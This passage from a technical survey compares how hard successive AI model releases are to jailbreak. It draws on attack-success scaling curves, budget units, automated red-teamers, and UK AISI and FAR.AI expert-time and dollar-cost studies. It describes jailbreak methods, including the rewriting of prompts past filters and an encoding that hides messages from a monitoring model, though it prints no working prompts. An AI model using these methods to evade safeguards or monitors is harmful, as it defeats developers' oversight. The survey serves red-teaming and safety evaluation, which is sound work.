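| 100 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
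| 3,000 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

A tenfold increase in attempts would leave 58% of the unbroken requests still unbroken at the exponent measured at 100 attempts, but only 22% at the exponent measured at 3,000. The formula of Hughes and colleagues also predicts some rise in the exponent, because the unbroken share can't fall steeply while it is still close to 100%. But in their curve, fitted to the first 100 attempts, the exponent reaches only 0.28 over this range.

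The barrier model also best forecast the unbroken share between 100 and 10,000 attempts. For this AI model and judge, it was typically off by about 7%, while the Beta model was off by a factor of 1.7 and the power law by a factor of 1.6. The barrier model also did best on Qwen2.5 3B and under every judge that Biroli tried.

This conflicts less with the results of Feng and colleagues than it seems to. They tested the Beta model over a tenfold extension, and Biroli found that the two mathematical models were equally accurate on Qwen2.5 3B up to about 300 attempts. The errors Feng and colleagues found were mostly underestimates of the attacker's success, as one would expect if the exponent rises. Hughes and colleagues also found that the curves for some models, including GPT-4o, bent slightly in the attacker's favor. The rise is probably real, at least for random noise against models of this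 size. Biroli tested no models larger than 9 billion parameters, so it could be weaker or absent on frontier models.

Biroli also looked for the barriers inside Qwen2.5 3B. He found a direction in the model's internal activations that predicted which variations would work, and adjusted the noise to move along it. Lowering the predicted barrier by about one standard deviation raised the success rate from 5.6% to 16.4%. Raising the barrier by a similar amount cut the rate to 2.2%, and random adjustments made almost no difference. This is good evidence for the account of what happens within a request. But the shape of the budget curve depends on the spread across requests, and the only evidence about that spread is that a normal distribution fits well.

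Biroli's fitted values of $\mu$ can't be used to compare two releases, because he tuned the strength of the noise separately for each model so that the median request succeeded on 1% to 5% of attempts. Adjusting the attack until each model fails about equally often removes the difference that a comparison of releases is supposed to measure. Using the same setting for every model would not have been fair either, because he mostly added noise to the numerical representation of the text, whose scale differs between model families.

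Tuning has a large effect. On Qwen2.5 3B, doubling the noise from 0.024 to 0.048 raised the median success rate from 0.1% to 4.5% and lowered $\mu$ from 6.8 to about 3. Across Biroli's four safety-trained models, $\mu$ ranges only from 2.75 to 4.40. A developer could avoid the problem by applying the same character changes to the text for both releases. The barrier model also fitted that attack well, although Biroli tried the attack on only one target.

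His comparisons of $\sigma$ are more useful because they show how the curves differ in shape when their starting points are similar. With the same $\mu$, a model with a larger $\sigma$ has more easy requests and more very hard ones. It does worse at small budgets and better at large ones, so the barrier model also predicts that curves cross.

### Whether growth turns exponential

A power law, even one with a drifting exponent, leaves the attacker with a long tail of stubborn requests. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that a strong attack can remove the tail. Their formula for the unbroken share adds an exponential term:

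$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\lambda N}$$

The rate $\lambda$ is above zero only if even the safest request has some minimum chance of being broken on each attempt. When that minimum is small, $\lambda$ is about equal to it. If an attack gives every request at least a 0.5% chance of being broken per attempt, then at most 0.7% of requests should remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts, and at most 0.004% after 2,000.

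Halder and colleagues' attack adds optimised text to the user's own harmful request, so it is a jailbreak in the sense used here, although they call it prompt injection. On Llama 3.2 3B, the unbroken share fell slowly without the attack, like a power law, and much faster with it. On a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, the decline stayed close to a power law even under attack.

If this is right, the same attack could put a predecessor in the exponential regime and its successor in the power-law one. The effort ratio between the two models would then become very large at high success rates, because the attacker could quickly succeed on the last remaining requests with the old model but not with the new one.

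Biroli thinks that the reported crossover may come from the size of the test. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once the attacker has broken nearly all the others, the unbroken share depends only on that request's chance of survival, which falls exponentially. To check this, he drew random subsets of his 400 requests. Each subset followed the barrier model until its hardest request determined the unbroken share, which happened later in larger subsets. Under the more lenient judge, the crossover on Qwen2.5 3B came at around 100 attempts, largely because of false positives on the hardest requests. Under the stricter judge, the crossover estimated from the barrier model was at about 20,000 attempts.

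The finite list of requests explains the crossover in Biroli's experiments, but he used random noise, whereas Halder and colleagues used optimised attacks. An optimised attack may well raise every request's chance of success in a way that noise does not. Repeating the subset test with an optimised attack would help to settle this. If the crossover stayed at the same number of attempts as the list grew, the finite list could not be the cause.

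The dispute has little practical effect on most comparisons. On a list of 400 requests, the hardest one accounts for a quarter of a percentage point of ASR. The dispute matters mainly to someone who wants to know whether every request would succeed with enough attempts.

### How far to extrapolate

The safest effort ratio involves no extrapolation. In the worked example, suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts per request on both the old model and the first new one. The success rate reaches 47% after 1,000 attempts on the new model and after 100 on the old one, so the effort ratio is 10. The tester can read off the ratio at any lower success rate in the same way. Both curves are measured over this range, so these ratios don't depend on which formula is correct.

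Extrapolating from about 100 attempts to 1,000 is reasonable with the Beta or barrier model if an error of two or three percentage points is acceptable. Extrapolating to 10,000 is much riskier. Only the barrier model has done it well, and only for random noise on two small Qwen models. None of these formulas applies to an attacker who learns from failed attempts, because $p$ then changes during the attack. The parameters are also specific to each combination of attack, model, judge and request list, so a forecast for character noise does not apply to persuasion.

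A small error in the exponent causes a large error in the forecast number of attempts. Suppose an attacker has broken half the requests after 100 attempts, and a tester wants to know how many attempts it would take to break 95%. The Beta forecast is about 215,000 attempts with an exponent of 0.30, but only about half that, 107,000, if the exponent is 10% higher, at 0.33.

If the exponent drifts upward, extrapolating with a fixed exponent also tends to overstate the newer model's resistance. Attacks on the older model often reach the target success rate within the measured range, while the newer model's figure comes from the extrapolated curve. With a rising exponent, attacks on the newer model would reach the target with less effort than forecast, so the real effort ratio would be smaller than estimated.

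Adding requests often improves the estimate more than adding attempts at each request. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ most precisely with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. But runs this short can't show whether the exponent drifts after more attempts. A sensible compromise is to make a few attempts at each request on a long list and many more at a random subset of them.

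### Requests that never broke

If 100 attempts at a request all fail, the chance $p$ that a single attempt succeeds could be zero. It could also be 0.1%, in which case 100 attempts would all fail 90% of the time, but at least one of 10,000 would almost certainly succeed. The failures only put an upper bound on $p$, which after $M$ attempts with no successes is about $3/M$ at 95% confidence, or 3% after 100 attempts and 0.03% after 10,000.

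Such requests are best kept in the fit as censored results. For each one, the tester includes the probability that a request drawn from the assumed distribution would survive $M$ attempts, without assigning the request a particular $p$. Setting $p$ to zero makes the forecast too low, as in the simpler method above, and leaving the requests out makes the model look too weak. Biroli fitted requests one at a time and dropped those with fewer than three successes, which removed 20 of the 100 requests for Llama 3.1 8B. The model's $\mu$ fell from 2.75 to 2.05, so the median request appeared about twice as easy to break. Dropping requests would usually understate a successor's resistance more than its predecessor's, because a more resistant model has more requests with few or no successes.

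Some requests may be truly unbreakable by a given attack, for instance because a classifier blocks every variation. Feng and colleagues suggest an extended Beta model in which a share $\pi$ of requests has $p=0$:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx(1-\pi)\left[1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}\right]$$

The curve then levels off at $1-\pi$. A tester can't tell a chance of zero from a very small one in a short run, so the estimate of $\pi$ depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. Hughes and colleagues wrote that best-of-N may eventually jailbreak any request. Their formula implies this whatever data it is fitted to, because $aN^{-b}$ always goes to zero as $N$ grows. For a model with a strong classifier, a tester could give two forecasts, one in which the unbroken requests never break and one in which they follow the fitted curve.

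Censoring applies to the effort ratio too. If the predecessor reaches 50% after 40 attempts and the successor is still at 30% when the test ends at 1,000, the effort ratio at 50% is more than 25. Extrapolating a fitted curve might give a ratio of 200, but the measurement supports only the lower limit of 25.

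## Comparisons of attacks and models on a shared budget

An attacker may need 25 times as many attempts against the successor without needing 25 times as much total effort. The difference hardly matters for best-of-N, because every attempt takes about the same effort. But other attacks differ widely in how much work goes into one attempt, and the same attempt can take more computation on a larger model. A tester comparing how a new release resists several attacks therefore has to choose a unit for equalizing their budgets, and the choice can change the result.

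| Unit | What the tester counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Target calls | Responses from the target model | Length of prompts and responses, and all the work between calls |
| Attacker-model calls | Prompts written or revised by the attacker's own model | Ability of that model, and use of the target |
| Tokens | Text that the target (and sometimes the attacker model) processes | Size of the models, and text prepared beforehand |
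| Floating-point operations | Arithmetic done by all the models involved | Risk of detection, human work, and computation done before the test |
| Price | Money paid to run the models | Human work, and price changes that have nothing to do with resistance |

The right unit for the budget depends on what limits the attacker. Someone attacking a closed model through an account that the developer may suspend has to limit calls, but can do plenty of work between them. Someone who has downloaded an open model can call it as often as their hardware allows. *Fair ASR* uses target calls as its main unit because every attack on a closed model needs them and testers can count them exactly.

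*Beyond Attack Success Rate* discounts late successes because each extra call gives the developer another chance to detect the attack. A success after $K$ extra calls, out of at most $N$, scores $1-0.2(K/N)^2$, so an attack that uses its whole budget still keeps 80% of the credit. For one of the three attacks tested, every success counted as using the whole budget. Its discounted score was therefore exactly 80% of the ASR on all three target models, and didn't show which model took more effort to break. A budget curve would show this directly, without requiring a choice of penalty size.

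### One hundred calls per request

*Fair ASR* ran 11 attacks with up to 100 calls to the target model per request. Calls that were refused, blocked or used only for practice all counted towards the limit. The targets were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-4o. The judge was Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta. Three of the attacks use small sets of ready-made templates, and one is best-of-N. In the other seven, an attacker model (normally Qwen2.5 7B) writes or revises the prompts.

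The table shows the ASR of four of the attacks, averaged over the five targets, on 100 harmful requests from the public collection JailbreakBench. The rewriting attack rephrases a request and disguises it.

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting attack | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Tree search | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
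| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Iterative refinement | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

Tree search succeeds more often than best-of-N with few calls but less often with many. On Llama 3.1 8B alone, with HarmBench requests, tree search had a success rate of 60.5% after 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for best-of-N. After 100 calls, the rates were 91.5% for tree search and 96.0% for best-of-N.

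For comparing models, it matters more that different attacks can rank the same targets differently. *TRACE* (2026) defines a convenient measure of effort, the cost per successful jailbreak:

$$\hat c=\frac{\bar b}{\mathrm{ASR}}$$

where $\bar b$ is the average budget spent per request, including requests that never broke. Applying this formula to the HarmBench results in *Fair ASR* gives the following costs in target calls.

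| Target | Best-of-N: ASR | Best-of-N: calls per success | Tree search: ASR | Tree search: calls per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0% | 29 | 91.5% | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 25 | 94.5% | 12 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.0% | 40 | 58.0% | 106 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.0% | 86 | 22.5% | 381 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 118 | 85.0% | 32 |

GPT-4o is the most expensive target for best-of-N, and gpt-oss-120b is by far the most expensive for tree search. The two models are not predecessor and successor, but if gpt-oss-120b had replaced GPT-4o, the cost per success would have been 0.7 times as high with best-of-N and 12 times as high with tree search.

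The number of calls per success also depends on the call limit for each request. If every request had the same chance $p$ of breaking on each call, the average would be $1/p$ calls per success whatever the limit. On real lists, a higher limit means more calls wasted on requests that never break. For example, if half the requests have a 10% chance of breaking on each call and the other half never break, the average is 33 calls per success with a limit of 20, and 110 with a limit of 100. So the two models in a comparison need the same limit.

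### Work outside the target model

The rewriting attack makes very few calls to the target model but many to its own attacker model. To break 60% of the JailbreakBench requests on Llama 3.1 8B, it needed a limit of one target call per request and made 17.5 attacker calls per request, while iterative refinement needed a limit of 13 target calls and made 7.1 attacker calls. To break 90%, the rewriting attack needed 4 target calls and 30.3 attacker calls per request. The only other attack that did well on either measure at that level needed 82 target calls and 20.0 attacker calls.

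The rewriting attack uses so many attacker calls because a filter checks each new prompt, and the attacker model may have to rewrite the prompt up to ten times before it reaches the target. Neither count includes the filter's calls.

Counting only target calls could distort a comparison of releases. If a successor refuses clumsy prompts that its predecessor accepted, an attacker might spend twice as long polishing each prompt without making any more target calls. *Fair ASR* reports the two kinds of call separately rather than adding them together, which seems right because no single weighting would suit every attacker.

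Ready-made templates need no attacker calls, and one set of eight broke 90.7% of HarmBench requests on average over the five targets. *Fair ASR* acknowledges that it doesn't count the work of devising the templates. Counting computation also misses this work. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that looking up a finished jailbreak in a table would count as zero operations. It also argues that such jailbreaks soon stop being useful, because developers are likely to patch them in newer models.

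If they do, the attacker has to redo work that published templates used to save. This increases the attacker's effort, at least until someone publishes new templates, but a count that starts with the finished templates would leave that increase out.

### Counting computation

Computer security specialists have long rated systems by their work factor, the computation an attacker needs to break them. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to jailbreaks. They add up the operations performed by the target, the attacker model and the judge, plus the computation for gradients in attacks that use them. A model with $P$ parameters performs roughly $2PL$ operations to process $L$ tokens. They then plot the attack success rate (ASR) against the average computation per request and find how much computation is needed to reach an ASR of 50%.

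The tests covered ten open models of up to 8 billion parameters and three attacks of at most ten steps. The most useful results for comparing releases come from models of equal size. Tulu 3 is an open model whose developers published a version after each stage of training, and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with additional safety training. The table gives the number of operations, in trillions, needed to reach a 50% attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench, with the ASR after ten steps in brackets.

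| Model | Templates | Iterative refinement | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, supervised fine-tuning | 52 (50%) | not reached (42%) | not reached (31%) |
| Tulu 3, then preference training | 41 (67%) | 80 (75%) | 521 (52%) |
| Tulu 3, then reinforcement learning | 26 (90%) | 72 (79%) | 504 (54%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 21 (86%) | 31 (98%) | not reached (36%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 25 (83%) | 45 (75%) | 189 (67%) |

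The last version of Tulu 3 took about half as much computation to break with templates as the first one in the table. Each later stage of training made the model more useful but undid some of its resistance, so a newer version can be easier to break than an older one.

Safety training made Qwen3-4B moderately more resistant to refinement and slightly more resistant to templates, but much more vulnerable to the gradient attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the training used attacks in ordinary language, while the gradient attack finds odd strings of text that the training never covered. Even against refinement, the original model was more resistant at small budgets, and the safety-trained model overtook it only as the budget grew.

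The gains also varied by subject. Using templates, attackers needed about five times as much computation to break the safety-trained model on harassment as on cybercrime. On cybercrime and illegal activities, they had more success per operation against the safety-trained model than against the original.

The absolute figures need some caution because several of the totals in the table can't include all of the judge's computation. By the formula, a judge with 8 billion parameters reading about 2,000 tokens would use about 32 trillion operations at every step, which is more than those totals. Ratios between models of the same size are more reliable.

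Measuring effort in computation can also make a larger hosted model look harder to jailbreak than it is. The gradient attack needed 20 times as much computation on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion version. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step takes about 15 times as much computation, and the attacker needed only about a third more steps. With templates, the computation increased only 2.8-fold. Attackers who run an open model on their own hardware have to supply the extra computation themselves. With a hosted model, the developer supplies it and the attacker pays the listed price.

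Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that the number of operations doesn't depend on the hardware and can be converted into energy, time or money. That is a good argument for counting operations on open models, the only kind they tested, but it doesn't address the objection in *Fair ASR* about closed ones.

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) also compares four kinds of attack on a single scale of computation. The fitted curve rises quickly and then levels off, unlike the power law for best-of-N, which keeps rising towards 100%. Attacks that rewrite prompts in ordinary language tended to get more success per operation than attacks that optimise the text mathematically. Misinformation was typically easier to elicit than other kinds of harm. Once an attack's curve has levelled off, an attacker gains more by switching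 methods than by putting more computation into the same one.

### Long prompts and token budgets

A limit on the number of calls doesn't restrict how long each call can be. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) added long stretches of harmless text to harmful requests and asked how an attacker should divide a fixed number of tokens between longer prompts and more attempts. They ran each test case 100 times and used the results to estimate its chance of success and calculate the effect of repeated attempts.

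With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the best choice was about nine attempts with 1,000 tokens of added text each, although the same budget allowed 100 plain attempts. With 50,000 tokens, which allowed 500 plain attempts, the best choice was about five attempts with 10,000 tokens of added text each. Against Mistral 7B, however, longer prompts lowered the success rate from 58% to 54.5%, apparently because they made the model worse at carrying out the request.

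Shah and colleagues count only the tokens that the target processes. They leave out the effort of producing the harmless text, on the grounds that an attacker can do this once, in advance, with a small model. The long prompts appear to take even less effort when it is measured in calls, at 5 compared with 500. A successor that accepts much longer prompts than its predecessor lets the attacker send more text in each call, so testers who limit calls should also limit prompt length or report the tokens used.

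### The attacking model as part of the budget

None of these units measures the ability of the model that writes the attacks. *Fair ASR* repeated its tests with Mistral 7B as the attacker in place of Qwen2.5 7B, a model of about the same size. When Qwen wrote the prompts for iterative refinement, 58% of JailbreakBench requests succeeded against Llama 3.1 70B and 79% against the 8B version, so the larger model looked much more resistant. When Mistral wrote them, the rates were 83% and 81%, and that advantage disappeared. The averages over five targets usually changed much less, but a comparison of two releases depends on the results for individual models. Franco similarly changed the attacker between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

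Panfilov and colleagues studied the attacker's ability more systematically. The first version of their study, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, covers more than 500 pairs of attackers and targets. It reports that more capable models are better attackers and that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Success also correlated with the attacker's score on the social science questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, which may mean that jailbreaking is partly a matter of persuasion. The researchers used these results to derive a formula that predicts success from the capability gap between attacker and target.

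A developer who tests a more capable successor with the old attacker will therefore probably see the ASR fall, even if nobody improved the safety training. The successor really is harder to jailbreak for anyone who can't find a better attacker. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that this group could eventually include human attackers, whose abilities don't grow with each generation of models. But other attackers will get access to more capable models too, and the successor's advantage will shrink as they do.

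The capability gap leaves much of the difference between targets unexplained. The formula describes how success on one target changes with the attacker, not how two targets with different safety training compare. In *Fair ASR*, tree search with the same 7B attacker broke Llama 3.1 70B slightly more often than the much less capable 8B version, and in fewer calls, but it did far worse on gpt-oss-20b. Differences in training probably matter more here than differences in general ability.

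A developer can also train a model specifically to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI built its automated red-teamer by starting from GPT-5.5 and training it against a range of defending models. This took roughly as much computation as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for a production model. Most of the paper's tests concern prompt injection. On scenarios from a public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded more often than human red-teamers or GPT-5.5 with the same tools. It also beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of calls to the target. As with Gray Swan's two attackers, a budget counted in target calls leaves out the attacker's extra training.

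Whether feedback helps may also depend on the attacker's ability. In *Fair ASR*, random attempts overtook tree search as the number of calls grew. Wallace and colleagues found nearly the opposite with a stronger attacker, an internal OpenAI model. It did better when it revised its attack after each response than when it made the same number of independent attempts, and the gap grew with more calls. The two tests differ in other ways, including the task and OpenAI's use of a language model for the independent attempts as well. Still, a frontier model could plausibly use a refusal to improve its next attempt much more than a 7B model could.

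### A fixed attacker or the best one available

A tester can run the same attacker on a model and its successor, which helps show whether the target changed. The tester can instead use the best attacker available at each model's release, which shows how exposed that model was at the time. The following success rates are invented, and all use the same number of calls to the target.

| Attacker | Predecessor | Successor |
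|---|---|---|
| Best available when the predecessor came out | 40% | 20% |
| Best available when the successor came out | 60% | 40% |

The successor is more resistant to either attacker. But each model had a 40% failure rate at its own release, because attackers had improved as much as the model had. The unchanged predecessor's failure rate rose from 40% to 60% over the same period, which matters to anyone who still uses it.

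In a comparison published by OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues ran the same attacker, GPT-Red, on successive models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 in the same prompt injection scenarios. Its success rate fell steadily to below 4%. The comparison favours GPT-5.6, because GPT-Red had practised on models up to GPT-5.5 and OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on attacks and scenarios kept out of its training. The model resisted between just over half and 89% of these, depending on the set. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult attacks, so these results don't contradict the 4% figure, but they do make it a poor estimate of how the model would do against a strong attacker it had not trained against.

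Nobody can be sure which available attacker is best, and that can change quickly. In a separate test on three closed models, *Fair ASR* compared older attacks with a new one that combines several low-effort techniques. The test allowed 20 calls per request and used GPT-4o as the judge.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| Tree search | 50% | 12% | 43% |
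| Rewriting attack | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| New attack | 85% | 80% | 46% |

Under the best older attack for each model, the three look about equally exposed, at 50%, 54% and 43%. The new attack and its variants raise those figures to 85%, 80% and 57%. A tester who tried only tree search on Gemini 3.1 Pro would have thought it the most resistant of the three by a wide margin.

Choosing the best result afterwards also leaves out the calls needed to find the best method. A real attacker doesn't know in advance which method suits a new model, and trying four methods with 20 calls each takes 80 calls. A fairer test would let the attacker choose a method using a separate set of requests and count those calls toward the budget.

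*Claudini* (2026) reports that automated research discovered attack algorithms better than the previous state of the art. A report should therefore date any result for the best available attacker, just as it should give the name and version of the model that wrote the attacks when the attacker is fixed.

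## Expert hours and money needed to break a model

Counts of calls and computation leave out human work, which may be most of the effort against a well-defended model, because someone has to devise a technique before a program can run it. UK AISI measures this work by timing its own experts. FAR.AI instead estimates how many dollars an attacker with ready-made tools would spend.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

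UK AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, on biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to break the earlier system and over 7 hours to break the later one, a difference the institute puts at about 40-fold. It adds that the two universal jailbreaks, one already public and one new, performed similarly, so the extra hours did not simply produce a better attack.

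The 10 minutes exclude the time spent discovering the public technique, so the ratio is right only for an attacker who can look it up. If developing a new jailbreak for the first system would have taken three hours, the second system was only a little over twice as hard to break for someone starting from nothing. The second system can also lose its advantage quickly once someone publishes the technique that took seven hours to develop, because the next attacker then needs only minutes, at least until the developer blocks it.

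UK AISI doesn't name the two systems or say that one replaced the other. If they came from different developers, some of the 40-fold difference comes from something other than progress between releases.

### Differences by subject, developer and access

*State of Jailbreaks*, Davies's talk about the institute's work, gives approximate times for two other comparisons. The table shows them alongside the comparison over time.

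| Contrast | Faster break | Slower break | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | 40 |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

The effort needed to jailbreak a model varies almost as much with the subject of the request as it did between the systems in the 40-fold comparison. Developers have concentrated their strongest safeguards on biology, partly because a subject with few harmless uses is easier to block. A new model can therefore be 40 times as hard to break on biology and no harder on anything else. Davies thinks this explains why a model can look robust in its system card while people post harmful outputs from it within days. Safeguards can have gaps even within one subject,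 and UK AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

The third row suggests how much the choice of developer could have contributed to the 40-fold result. If the two systems came from developers whose safeguards already differed tenfold, progress over the six months would account for only a factor of four. This is just an illustration, but it shows why a claim about successive releases needs two models from the same developer.

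Access to a model's weights also makes a large difference. UK AISI's experts broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended closed ones, and in about the same time as poorly defended closed ones. Sometimes an attacker may not need a jailbreak. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, allow it to help develop cyber exploits.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says only that the expert time needed to break models is increasing for certain models and kinds of request. Its data support that claim, but not the general claim that newer models take longer to break.

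### Whether more capable models are harder to break

UK AISI tested whether more capable models are better at resisting attacks, using data from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan in which people attacked AI agents in a range of situations. The institute selected attacks covering several kinds of malicious request and used their average success rate on each model as a measure of robustness. It then compared this rate with the model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

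The relationship between capability and robustness was weak. A straight line through the data explains about 10% of the variation in robustness between models ($R^2$ = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). Davies says the more capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but both he and the institute conclude that robustness has come mainly from deliberate investment in safeguards.

The figure is limited as evidence about successive releases because it measures the success of selected attacks, not the effort needed to find new ones, so it shares some of the problems of replay tests. It also mixes models from different developers, and differences in their spending on safeguards may hide an effect of capability within one developer's models. GPQA is also a flawed measure of capability, as Davies admits. The result is good evidence that a model's capability doesn't reliably indicate how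 strong its safeguards are, but it doesn't show whether capability helps when everything else stays the same.

The competition's result is compatible with the finding by Panfilov and colleagues that attacks succeed much less often when the target is more capable than the attacker. Their attackers were mostly language models, some much weaker than the targets, while the competition used people. A person who is still more skilled than every target at this kind of manipulation would find little difference in how hard the models are to break.

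Greater model capability can even help the attacker. In an example from UK AISI, the attacker and the model communicate in a language or encoding that the separate monitoring model can't read. Upgrading the main model but keeping the old monitor could make this kind of attack easier.

### Six hours for GPT-5.5

In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that experts at UK AISI later developed a universal jailbreak for its cybersecurity safeguards in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acted as an agent over several turns.

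OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. UK AISI could not check whether the final version worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an unfinished system. OpenAI says the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other external tests, but that only shows that it fixed known problems.

The six-hour result and the seven-hour result in the earlier comparison come from tests on different subjects, so the difference does not show a decline in resistance. Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes that Davies gives for requests outside biology on another model. This suggests that at least one developer has extended strong protection to cybersecurity, although the comparison is loose.

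According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing of the next release, GPT-5.6, and developed some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the reported jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Without exact times for both models, we can't calculate an effort ratio between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but these results don't suggest another 40-fold jump.

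OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card gives a practical reason for the emphasis on universal jailbreaks: serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and an attacker who needed a separate jailbreak for each turn would face much higher costs and worse results. If each turn of a 100-turn task needed its own 10-minute jailbreak, the attacker would spend nearly 17 hours, almost three times the six hours it took to develop one technique for all of GPT-5.5's test requests. So a 10-minute jailbreak can be a serious failure or a fairly minor one, depending on whether the technique can be reused.

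### A price in dollars

FAR.AI's testers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly by adapting methods from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The testers tried the same 1,500 combinations on each model through its developer's API. Of these, 1,000 were random and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

There were 72 harmful requests in each of five subjects. Running every candidate jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so the testers used three rounds. A candidate first had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests in a subject, then on at least half of 24 others. Candidates that passed both rounds were tested on all 72, and FAR.AI counted a candidate as a universal jailbreak for that subject if it succeeded on at least 75%.

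*AI Security Leaderboard* reports that random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's candidates included 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

FAR.AI's best-known cost figures, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, are the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. Because an attacker usually needs only one jailbreak, FAR.AI also estimated the cost for someone who stops at the first.

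This imagined attacker takes candidates in random order and tries each on 8 requests. If at least 4 work, the attacker continues to 103 requests, enough to be reasonably sure that the candidate succeeds at least 75% of the time, and stops as soon as a candidate passes. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is

$$\text{cost}=c\,\bigl[8+s\,(103-8)\bigr]\times\frac{n}{W}\times R$$

Here $c$ is the average price of a query, $n$ is the number of candidates, $s$ is the share of them that pass the first check, and $W$ is the expected number that pass both checks. The factor $R$ is at least 1 and raises the cost when the successful candidates are near-copies of one another, because an attacker searching at random is then less likely to find one early.

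For example, suppose a query costs 20 cents, 5% of candidates pass the first check and one in 25 passes both. The attacker makes about 13 queries per candidate and tries 25 candidates, which costs about $64. If $R$ is 1.5, the estimate rises to $96.

The table gives FAR.AI's estimates for this attacker.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
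| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the prices. For cyber requests on Grok 4.5, the simple average is $24, but an attacker who stops at the first success pays $206, and one who skips the quick check and runs the full test on every candidate pays $954. This 40-fold range comes entirely from different assumptions about how the attacker works. FAR.AI found the same order under every set of assumptions it tried, with Grok cheapest, Gemini next, and no price for the other two.

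In one of these checks, FAR.AI required a higher success rate before calling a jailbreak universal, and the estimated cost fell. A more reliable jailbreak should be harder to find, but it takes fewer queries to confirm under FAR.AI's method. Much of the estimated cost evidently comes from checking that a jailbreak works, so developers and critics shouldn't treat it as a market price for breaking the model.

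### What the leaderboard shows about successive releases

The clearest comparison between releases is between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. The testers had not tailored the candidate jailbreaks to either model, which avoids the usual bias against the older one. Ten of the red-teamer's candidates were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more on it overall. Grok 4.5 was therefore harder to break in at most one subject, and probably somewhat easier in general.

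Even the improvement in biology is uncertain. FAR.AI's automated judges missed a third of the biology responses that people had counted as successful jailbreaks. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to pass. The ten successes on Grok 4.3 show that a jailbreak could pass, but the test may well have missed others. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI writes that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every subject tested on Grok 4.5, but its own technical results for biology contradict this.

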